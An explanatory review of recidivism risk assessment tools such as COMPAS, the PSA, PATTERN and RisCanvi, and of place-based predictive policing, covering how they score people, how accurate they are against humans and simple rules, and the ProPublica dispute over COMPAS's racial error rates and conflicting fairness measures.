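# Fairness, Transparency and Accountability in Recidivism Prediction and Predictive Policing

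## What the tools predict and where they are used

Recidivism prediction estimates how likely a defendant, a prisoner or a person on probation is to offend again. Predictive policing uses similar statistics to estimate where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. These estimates influence who waits for trial in jail, who leaves prison early and which streets police patrol. Most of the technology is old and fairly simple. *Efficiency vs. Equity* (Atkinson and Casagrande, 2026), a review of 56 studies of American tools, reports that criminal risk assessments do not use deep neural networks or large language models. Typical tools add up points on a score sheet or use logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability.

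### Predicting reoffending

A risk assessment tool is a questionnaire or model that uses facts about a person to estimate how likely they are to be rearrested, be reconvicted or miss court. The result is a risk score, which may be a number (such as 1 to 10) or a band (low, medium or high). Nearly all of these tools use age and criminal history. Some also use factors that can change, such as drug use, work or housing, and collecting this information usually requires an interview with the person.

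Judges deciding on bail in Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey, Utah and many counties in other states can consult the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, lists nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, missed court dates before that, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The PSA uses four of these factors to score the risk of missing court, seven to score the risk of a new arrest, and five to score the risk of a new arrest for violence. The first two scores run from 1 to 6, and the third is converted to a flag that is present or absent. Each locality writes its own table matching scores to conditions of release. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*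 stresses that the judge still makes the decision.

COMPAS requires much more information. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's one-page profile, *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, the tool has 137 items, includes a compulsory interview and takes about an hour to complete. The items cover friends, family, living situation, recreation and attitudes as well as the criminal record. Northpointe developed the tool in 2004 and sells it by subscription. In its user guide, Northpointe (2011) says that agencies use COMPAS for decisions on placement, supervision and case management, and describes separate models for general and violent recidivism. A sample report from Northpointe shows each result as a "decile score" from 1 to 10, under a ruler marked low, medium and high. A decile is a rank within a comparison group. An 8 means that a person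 scored higher than roughly 70% of that group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending.

Prisons and probation services in England and Wales use the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which dates from 2001 and combines formulas with an official's judgement. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Identified needs of offenders, custody and community, 31 October 2024* (2025), an assessment contains statistical estimates of reoffending and the assessor's rating of how likely the person is to cause serious harm, and staff use both to draw up a sentence plan. The simplest formula uses only age, gender and criminal history. It gives a percentage chance of reoffending within 12 and 24 months, according to the Prison Reform Trust's *Offender Management and sentence planning*. Two other formulas also use the assessor's answers on matters such as accommodation, drug misuse and temper control.

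Statewatch's *UK*, an April 2025 article from a civil liberties group, counts 9,420 OASys assessments in one week of January 2025 and lists bail among the decisions that OASys informs. This appears to conflict with the ministry's statement that people on remand get no OASys assessment because no court has convicted them. Any influence on bail would presumably come from an assessment made during an earlier sentence. OASys is being replaced, and the UK government's *Prisons and probation* records the national launch of the new system's sentence-planning part in April 2026.

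In US federal prisons, a person's risk score affects how long they serve. The First Step Act of 2018 required a risk tool, which became PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *PATTERN Risk Assessment* lists version 1.3 as current. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes, plus another 5 days if they are at minimum or low risk and their risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments.

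On the women's form in the *PATTERN 1.3 score sheets*, hosted by the defence lawyers' association NACDL, 8 to 38 points on the general scale is low risk and 39 to 52 is medium. A woman with 42 points who has completed no programmes is medium risk. Completing eleven programmes would subtract 8 points and bring her to 34, in the low band. Her overall level would be low only if her separate violence score were also low, because the higher of the two levels counts.

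Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, describe it as a logistic regression with 43 inputs. Twenty are fixed, such as the age at which a person's criminal activity began, and 23 can change, such as education. Cut-offs on the predicted risk sort prisoners into low, medium and high risk levels. Psychologists, social workers and lawyers on the prison staff use the level in evaluations that judges consider when a prisoner asks for parole. The level also influences sentence conditions and rehabilitation programmes.

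These tools predict different events. The PSA predicts whether a person will miss a hearing or be arrested before trial. PATTERN's main outcome is any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, excluding traffic offences other than drink- or drug-driving. RisCanvi predicts whether a person will begin serving a new prison sentence within five years. The data for every tool include only recorded outcomes, so they miss crimes that nobody reports or solves.

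### Predicting where crime will occur, and who will be involved

The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, divides predictive policing into two types. Place-based policing gives officers a map of where crime is forecast to occur. Person-based policing gives them the names of people forecast to offend or become victims. Person-based forecasts resemble recidivism scores, but they can include people who are not facing a charge or serving a sentence.

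PredPol, a company founded in 2012, sold one of the first place-based systems. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) reports that almost sixty US cities used it by 2015. The software divided a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet, roughly a city block, and computed a risk for every box in every shift. It used the type, time and place of each past crime, but no census data, incomes or names.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, published the method, which adapts a model that seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The risk in a box at time *t* is

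risk(*t*) = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

where *tᵢ* is the time of each past crime. The first term, μ, is the box's long-term rate, which is high if the box saw a lot of crime over the past 365 days. The second term is a temporary boost. Burglars often return to the same place soon after a success, so each crime raises the estimate at once by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed that ω sets. Over its whole life, one crime adds θ expected further crimes.

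As an invented example, suppose a box has a long-term rate of 0.01 crimes a day, or between three and four a year, θ is 0.2, and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary raises the estimate by 0.02 to 0.03 a day, three times the usual level. Half of that increase is gone after a week, and after a month the estimate is down to about 0.011. The increases from two burglaries in the same week would add together. A quiet block can therefore outrank one with chronically high crime for a few days and then no longer appear on the map.

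The software has to estimate μ, θ and ω from records that do not show which crimes were "aftershocks". It starts with a guess for each value and uses these to calculate the probability that each crime followed from each earlier crime in the box, and the probability that it belongs to the background. It then recalculates μ, θ and ω from those probabilities and repeats the two steps until the values barely change. The model does not account for the possibility that a police patrol cut a run of crimes short.

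The last step is to rank the boxes. In the trials that Mohler and colleagues ran in Los Angeles, the map for each twelve-hour shift showed the 20 highest-ranked boxes in each police division, and officers had instructions to "get in the box" when they had time. In the large, unnamed US jurisdiction that Jabri studied, the number was 24 per district and shift. Because boxes are selected by rank, an estimated risk that is high enough on a calm day may be too low on a bad one. The selection also depends on which crimes are included. Jabri's jurisdiction used assaults, robberies, vehicle thefts, car break-ins and reports of gunfire until November 2019, when it added residential and commercial burglary and the software produced a different set of boxes for the same streets.

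### The basic measures, on 1,000 people

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people from 1 to 10, and a court sets the threshold for high risk at 6, flagging everyone who scores 6 or above. The court flags 500 people. Two years later, 500 of the 1,000 have reoffended, including 300 of those flagged.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 300 | 500 |
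| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the whole group that has the predicted outcome, for example 50% if 500 of 1,000 people have it. It depends heavily on which outcome is recorded and how long people are followed. Among people who left US federal prisons in fiscal year 2019, the National Institute of Justice found a base rate of 27.0% after one year and 44.8% after three. For violent rearrest, the three-year rate was 17.2%. Singh and Castillo put Catalonia's rate at 39%, but that counts returns to prison over five years, so these figures do not show which place has more reoffending.

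The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who reoffended, here 300 of 500, or 60%. A judge who sees a high score would want to know this share.

The *false positive rate* uses a different group, the 500 people who did not reoffend. The court flagged 200 of them, so the rate is 40%. It matters most to a person who would not have reoffended. The *false negative rate* is the share of reoffenders whom the court did not flag, 200 of 500, also 40%.

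The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of flags that turn out wrong, and both happen to be 40% in this table. Changing the threshold separates them. If the court flags only people who score 9 or 10, and 150 of the 200 people flagged reoffend, the positive predictive value rises to 75%, so a quarter of the flags are wrong. The false positive rate falls to 10%, because only 50 of the 500 non-reoffenders are flagged, but the false negative rate rises to 70%. The tool and its scores are the same, but the court has chosen a different balance between detaining people needlessly and releasing people who go on to offend, a choice that statistics alone cannot settle.

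To grade a tool without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the court in the example kept only the original flag and discarded the scores, the reoffender would rank higher in 36% of such pairs, the non-reoffender in 16%, and 48% would tie, for an AUC of 0.60. PATTERN's AUC is between 0.745 and 0.776 in the National Institute of Justice's review. AUC measures only ranking, so it would stay the same if a tool doubled everyone's estimated risk.

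### Origins, and what is in dispute

For decades officials judged the risk of reoffending by interview and experience. The Council of State Governments Justice Center (2013) dates structured tools to the 1970s, when fixed lists of facts, mostly about a person's past, began to replace that judgement. US federal parole authorities used one called the Salient Factor Score. Later tools also covered needs that treatment might address. Atkinson and Casagrande cite research showing that between 75% and 97% of American probation, parole and community corrections agencies had some kind of tool by the early 2000s. The bail reform movement then brought the tools to the pretrial stage, as an alternative to making release depend on ability to pay. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures created the PSA in 2013 from 1.5 million case records. APPR notes that only about half were usable, because the rest were incomplete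 or involved defendants who had stayed in jail and so could not miss court or be rearrested. Police forecasting developed separately. William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, promoted the idea with federal officials in the late 2000s. The National Institute of Justice funded seven agencies to develop models in 2009, and backed projects in Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2011.

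People disagree about whether all these tools are accurate, whether they are fair and who can check them. A tool's accuracy needs to be compared with that of the judge, parole board or crime analyst who would otherwise decide alone. The debate about fairness took its current form when ProPublica (2016) reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. A defence lawyer can check a client's PSA score by hand using the published points, whereas COMPAS is proprietary.

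## How accurate the predictions are

COMPAS is right about roughly 65% of the defendants in the records from Broward County, Florida, that ProPublica published and many later studies reuse. A rule that predicts nobody will reoffend gives a baseline for judging that figure. In one widely used sample of 1,000 of these defendants, police rearrested 48% within two years, so the rule is right 52% of the time. For violent rearrest the base rate is 11%, so the rule is right 89% of the time.

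### Against laypeople

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that statistical prediction almost always outperforms unaided human judgement, and most studies since have supported him. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported an exception in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each 50 short descriptions of real Broward County defendants. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after each answer whether they had been right.

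In Dressel and Farid's study, the median participant was right 62.8% of the time and COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*. When Dressel and Farid used the participants' majority answer for each defendant, COMPAS was not significantly more accurate. A second group of participants also saw each defendant's race, and their majority answers were right 66.5% of the time.

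Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that this design made the task unusually easy for people, because the descriptions contained little except strong predictors and the constant feedback taught participants how often defendants reoffend. They reran the experiment with 645 participants, who gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and gave feedback to a random subset. They also added violent rearrest in Broward County as a second outcome, and two datasets from other states scored with the LSI-R, another common risk assessment tool. For the LSI-R cases, some participants saw a short description and others saw ten further factors, such as employment and substance use.

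The 2018 result replicated on the original data. Participants were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression the team fitted. The tools had a larger advantage in predicting violent rearrest. COMPAS and the regression were both right 89% of the time, compared with 83% for participants with feedback and 60% for those without.

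That last gap is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that nobody would reoffend would also have been 89% accurate. Participants did worse mainly because they overestimated how many defendants would reoffend, although the screen told them the base rate. Ranking is a better test because a general tendency to guess high does not affect it. In the LSI-R data from a southwestern state, participants who had the longer descriptions but no feedback placed 58% of the reoffenders in the half they considered riskiest, compared with 50% expected by chance, 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the team's regression. In the other LSI-R dataset, the figures were closer together, at 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the regression. The extra information improved the regression's ranking but barely improved that of participants, who had ranked defendants about as well as the models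 did when both had only the short descriptions.

Dressel and Farid replied, in Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, that feedback was a fair substitute for the years of experience judges and probation officers have. Lin and colleagues have the stronger argument on bail and sentencing, because judges may never find out what happened to a defendant, and they learn little from experience without knowing the outcomes. But neither team tested judges, and both gave participants summaries without the irrelevant or misleading material found in a real case file. Dressel also objects that 65% to 70% accuracy is too low for decisions that can keep someone in jail for weeks, and this objection does not depend on which team is right about feedback.

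### Against judges

Comparing the predictions with judges' decisions is difficult because nobody knows whether the defendants whom judges jailed would have missed court or committed a crime if released. The defendants whose outcomes are known are not a random sample, because judges chose whom to release. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. In court, the judge sees that 40 of them are drunk or threatening and jails them; 24 of these would have reoffended if released. The judge releases the other 60, and 12 reoffend. A model trained on the released defendants would estimate a 20% risk for everyone with this record, although the true rate across all 100 is 36%. It would predict 8 reoffenders among the 40 jailed defendants if they were released, when there would have been 24. The model would appear to make better decisions than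 the judge, but only because its data omit the behaviour the judge saw in court.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, 2018) used bail cases from New York City to try to get round the lack of outcomes for jailed defendants. Courts there assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. A lenient judge therefore releases some people whom a stricter judge would have jailed, and their outcomes are on record. Researchers can use the model to pick the riskiest of the people the lenient judge released and count them as jailed, until the total matches the number the stricter judge jailed.

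In a hypothetical example, two judges each receive 100 comparable defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 reoffend, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 reoffend. Because the lenient judge released all 90, we know which of them reoffended and can calculate what would have happened if the ten with the highest model scores had been jailed instead. If six of those ten had reoffended, jailing them would leave 80 people free, of whom 12 reoffend, three fewer than under the strict judge.

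The study's best-known figures come from simulating a full change of policy, in which crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or the jailing rate could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. The model mainly predicted failure to appear in court, which the study counts as crime and which New York law told judges to consider when setting bail. Because the simulation releases some defendants whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from those of similar defendants who were released. This makes the 41.9% figure less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges.

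Researchers have not settled how to fill in the unknown outcomes of detained defendants. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) trained models to predict missed court dates on 90,732 Pennsylvania cases and handled detained defendants in five ways. One version assumed that all of them would have come to court, another assumed that none would, and a third left them out. A fourth gave extra weight to released defendants who resembled detained ones, and a fifth gave detained defendants the outcomes of the most similar released ones. On cases with known outcomes, all five scored between about 10 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, so the records cannot show which assumption is right. The choice still changed the predictions, sometimes by more than switching to a different type of model did.

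Randomised trials give stronger evidence, and the first results were unfavourable to the PSA. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers computed the PSA for every arrested person and showed it to the judge in a randomly chosen half of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of the eventual total. No defendant had bail set by the tool alone, so they could calculate only upper and lower limits for how its errors would compare with the judge's. Those limits still showed that always following the PSA's recommendation would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it than the judge did. The team found no significant offsetting gain in catching people who would have offended or missed court. They varied the weight of a needless cash bail from 0.01 to 100 times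 that of a missed offence and never found the tool preferable to the judge. Llama 3, a 2024 language model far weaker than today's, erred in the same direction when given the same facts.

In a newer trial in Utah, judges tended to be harsher than the PSA recommended, whereas in Dane County they tended to be more lenient. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 Utah cases that judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Where judges did not see the PSA, they imposed cash bail against its recommendation to release in 52.7% of cases, and released someone against its recommendation in 5.0%. The corresponding figures in Dane County were 9.4% and 20.7%. Each locality writes its own table for turning PSA scores into recommendations, so a harsh recommendation may reflect local policy more than poor prediction. A finding that the tool does better or worse than judges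 in one county therefore cannot be assumed to hold in another.

The Utah records suggest that the tool's recommendations and the judges' decisions each reflected information that the other lacked. Among people whom judges released without seeing the PSA, the two-year rearrest rate was 9.8% if the tool also recommended release and 17.4% if it did not. Among people for whom the tool recommended release, the rate was 14.0% for those who received cash bail and 9.8% for those who did not. The second comparison is weaker, because time in jail can itself prevent or provoke offending. More broadly, Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score estimates what happens if the court does nothing, not whether bail would help. Some defendants will reoffend either way, and cash bail makes others more likely to reoffend.

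### Against simpler models

Even where a tool predicts better than people, a much simpler one may be just as accurate. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), co-written by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, reports a search of the Broward County data for the best short list of if-then rules. One such list predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no rearrest for everyone else. Across ten rounds of testing on cases held back from training, the lists averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference well within the variation between rounds.

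Dressel and Farid similarly found that a logistic regression using only age and the number of previous convictions reached 67% accuracy, according to GCN (2018). Farid called it "kind of obvious" that young people with long records are high-risk. They also built simple and complex models with two to seven features, and all of them reached about the same accuracy, according to Science News' *Are computers better than people at predicting who will commit another crime?*.

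Critics often compare predictions based on two facts with COMPAS's 137 items, which is unfair to COMPAS. equivant's (formerly Northpointe's) *Official Response to Science Advances* points out that most of the 137 items describe needs, such as treatment, and do not enter the risk score. This correction weakens the contrast but does not make COMPAS more accurate. Because the formula is secret, courts pay for a score they cannot inspect, even though rules short enough to fit on a card predict about as well.

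Bail decisions allow a similar shortcut. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) gives a points table for the risk of missing court that uses only two facts:

| Age | Points | Missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

A 23-year-old who has missed one court date scores 12, and a 40-year-old who has missed two scores 10. With a threshold of 10.5, the court would release the older defendant and hold the younger one. The study found that rules like this beat judges and matched a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that used every available fact. The selective labels problem also affects its comparison with judges.

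Predictions can improve beyond this limit when a model has new facts about people. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, the extra LSI-R factors improved the regression's ranking, while using more complex models on the same few facts has added little.

### Against the task in policing

Place-based predictive policing looks far less accurate than the predictions described above. In October 2023 the news organisation The Markup published an analysis of 23,631 predictions that Geolitica, formerly PredPol, made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. All were for places that officers did not then patrol, so a police presence could not have deterred the crime. Fewer than 100 predictions, or below 0.5%, matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

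These numbers can't be judged without a base rate. A hypothetical town of 700 boxes with two police shifts a day has 511,000 combinations of box and shift in a year. If residents report 511 burglaries, each in a different combination, a box picked at random has a 0.1% chance of containing one during a given shift. Software with a hit rate of 0.5% would therefore be five times as accurate as chance, while a rate of 0.1% would be no better than chance. Almost any forecast of crime on one city block over a few hours will be wrong, even if some blocks really are at greater risk.

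Police already know which blocks have the most crime, so a crime analyst's map is a better comparison than chance. In the trials by Mohler and colleagues, the software's boxes contained between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as those chosen by analysts, though some members of that team had founded PredPol. Software with that advantage could still have a hit rate as low as Plainfield's. At 0.5%, officers would visit 200 boxes for every one where a predicted crime occurs. Whether the advantage is worth having depends on what officers do in the boxes and how much their visits burden residents. Plainfield's police told The Markup that they had hardly used the predictions.

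### When equally accurate models disagree

Accuracy is an average, so two equally accurate models can misclassify different people. If each misclassifies 35 of the same 100 prisoners, they might get the same 35 wrong and give identical predictions for everyone, or they might share no errors and give different predictions for 70. Those 70 prisoners' risk levels would then depend on which model the authorities bought. Researchers call such differences between equally accurate models *predictive multiplicity*, and earlier studies found a good deal of it in the COMPAS data.

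Singh and Castillo used data on 17,542 releases from prison in Catalonia between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi was trained on. They built points-based models with whole-number weights, in which progress in rehabilitation can never raise a person's score, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom reoffended within five years. They also tested CatBoost, a more complex tree-based model that an outside audit had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi.

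| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Points-based model | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest-risk policy | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders whom the model flags and the share of non-reoffenders whom it does not. Predicting that nobody reoffends would score 50% on this measure and 71% on ordinary accuracy, so RisCanvi's ordinary accuracy of 71.5% is barely better than that. It missed more than four in five reoffenders. A lower cut-off would have caught more of them, so its poor performance is partly due to where the cut-off was set. The points-based model performed about as well as CatBoost, which extends the finding about simple rules to a 2026 study in another country.

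Singh and Castillo then collected 78 points-based models with nearly the same accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. The weights on individual factors varied widely between models, but the predictions mostly did not. Two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction for a person 91% of the time, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. The other 30% or so somewhat overstates how arbitrary the predictions are, since a different prediction from just one of the 78 models is enough to put a person in that group. Most people in it had scores close to the threshold.

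For these cases the study proposes a *lowest-risk policy*, which gives each prisoner the lowest score that any model in the pool produces. It bases this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Prisoners usually cannot see the scoring rule, let alone show that an equally good one would have given them a lower score, so the policy automatically gives them the score they would have won in a successful appeal. Different prisoners therefore get their scores from different models, although each score still comes from one readable table of points.

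Compared with the average single points-based model, the policy would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer of the 1,881 people and missed about 77 more reoffenders. Some of that improvement probably comes from flagging fewer people overall. The training data for 2015 to 2018 contained only people who had already reoffended, because five years had not yet passed for the rest, which raised the base rate to about 55% in the training data, against 29% in the test data. Models trained on such data tend to overestimate risk, so raising a single model's threshold might have achieved part of the same improvement.

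## The COMPAS dispute and the conflict between fairness measures

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the ProPublica article that started the dispute over COMPAS, compared two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter. She received a risk score of 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools. He received a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

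The argument against COMPAS depends on the figures for the whole county, because two hand-picked examples cannot show how often a tool is wrong. Borden's age probably explains much of her score. In ProPublica's own analysis, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to score above the low-risk band.

### ProPublica's figures

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained scores from the sheriff's office for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then searched court and jail records up to April 2016 for the same names and dates of birth. A check of 400 cases found errors in 3.75%. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, excluding traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances and arrests for failing to appear in court.

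COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica set its threshold at 5, so it counted everyone with a medium or high score as flagged. It believed it had two full years of records for 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
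| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly for about 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants, but its errors differed by race. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated higher risk. White defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than Black defendants who did to have received a low score. The separate score for violent crime had a similar gap, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. Only 20% of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent crime, though that is nearly twice the base rate of 11%.

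### The defence of COMPAS

Northpointe's researchers, William Dieterich and colleagues, answered with a critique that judged the tool by its positive predictive value, which was about the same for both groups (a property called predictive parity). ProPublica quotes the company as calling the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. Northpointe also said the error rates were of no practical use to criminal justice agencies. This argument has some logic, since an official deciding about a defendant knows the score but not the outcome.

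Three researchers outside the company came to the same verdict. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants using a standard from educational testing, under which a test is unbiased if a given score predicts the same result whoever gets it. They found these rates of rearrest:

| COMPAS band | White defendants | Black defendants |
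|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

COMPAS also ranked people about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. Flores and colleagues found that race made no significant difference to the chance of rearrest in a regression that included age, sex and the COMPAS score.

Reoffending rates in each band were close, but Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants in every band, the opposite of what one would expect if COMPAS exaggerated their risk. The differences were wider for violent rearrest, with rates in the high band of 47% for Black defendants and 38% for white defendants. Some of the difference may arise because each band combines three or four scores, and Black defendants may have higher scores within a band.

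Flores and colleagues did not endorse using risk assessment at sentencing. They worried that a mistaken accusation of bias would stall reforms that could shrink the prison population and help minorities most.

### Disputes over method

Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had developed them for people on probation or parole. ProPublica replied, in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, that Broward County mainly uses the scores before trial. If the scales are unsuitable for that purpose, the county is at fault for using them that way, and the error rates are still the ones its defendants faced.

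Northpointe and Flores et al. both objected that ProPublica had counted medium scores as high risk. ProPublica pointed to Northpointe's user guide, which says that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. It also recalculated the false positive rates with only high scores flagged, and got 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Each side can cite this result, because the stricter threshold raises the ratio between the groups from about two to about three but reduces the gap from 21 percentage points to 11.

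The regression behind another of ProPublica's headline claims is less reliable. It found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to score above low than white defendants of the same sex and age band with the same number of prior offences, degree of charge and later record of reoffending. Flores and colleagues objected to using later reoffending to explain scores, since a later arrest cannot influence an earlier score. ProPublica replied that it was trying to find a link between race and scores, not to forecast anything. That aim is reasonable, but the regression groups age into only three bands and leaves out most of what the COMPAS questionnaire covers. If Black defendants were younger within each band, or differed on something the regression omits, race would appear to raise scores even if the tool did not use race.

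ProPublica made two plainer mistakes. It concluded that the score worked differently by race, but the result it relied on had a p-value of 0.0578, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time. That is weak evidence from a sample of more than 10,000 people. Then, in its reply to Northpointe, it cited *likelihood ratios*, which measure how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending. Because the ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, ProPublica concluded that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. Its own table shows the opposite, with 59% of those white defendants reoffending and 63% of those Black defendants. A higher score raises the odds more for white defendants, but their odds start lower.

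*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had dropped non-reoffenders whom it could not follow for two full years but had kept reoffenders assessed just as late. This raised the base rate of reoffending in the data from about 36% to 45% and also inflated the positive predictive value. The false positive rate barely changes when the error is corrected, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. The finding that started the dispute therefore still holds after the correction, but anyone who reuses the dataset to study base rates should be cautious.

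### Why both sets of figures can be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' findings are connected by arithmetic. If *p* is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then for any group and any threshold

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula can be derived by counting people. The tool correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders. The positive predictive value determines the number of wrong flags relative to correct ones. At 60%, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of non-reoffenders, which is why the formula includes *p*/(1 − *p*), the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders.

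Group A is the invented group of 1,000 people from earlier, of whom 500 reoffended. Group B is a second invented group of 1,000 people, of whom 400 reoffended.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 500 | 400 |
| Flagged | 500 | 400 |
| Flagged and reoffended | 300 | 240 |
| Flagged and did not reoffend | 200 | 160 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
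| False positive rate | 40% (200 of 500) | 26.7% (160 of 600) |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the court misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who would not have reoffended is one and a half times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, because group B has fewer wrong flags and more non-reoffenders.

The court can equalise the false positive rates only by making another measure worse. It could flag another 80 of group B's non-reoffenders, which would raise the rate there to 40%, but then only half of group B's flags would be correct. Or it could lower group A's rate to 26.7%. To keep group A's flags 60% reliable, it could then flag only 333 people there instead of 500, and it would miss 60% of the group's reoffenders.

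In Broward County, the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders was 1.63 times as high among Black defendants as among white defendants. COMPAS also flagged a share of Black reoffenders that was 1.38 times the share of white reoffenders it flagged. Its positive predictive value was slightly higher for Black defendants, which narrows the gap in false positive rates by a factor of 0.85. Multiplying these three factors gives 1.91, the ratio between the two groups' false positive rates. The difference in base rates is the largest factor, but the gap also depends on the share of reoffenders the tool flags in each group, and therefore on how the scores are distributed around the threshold.

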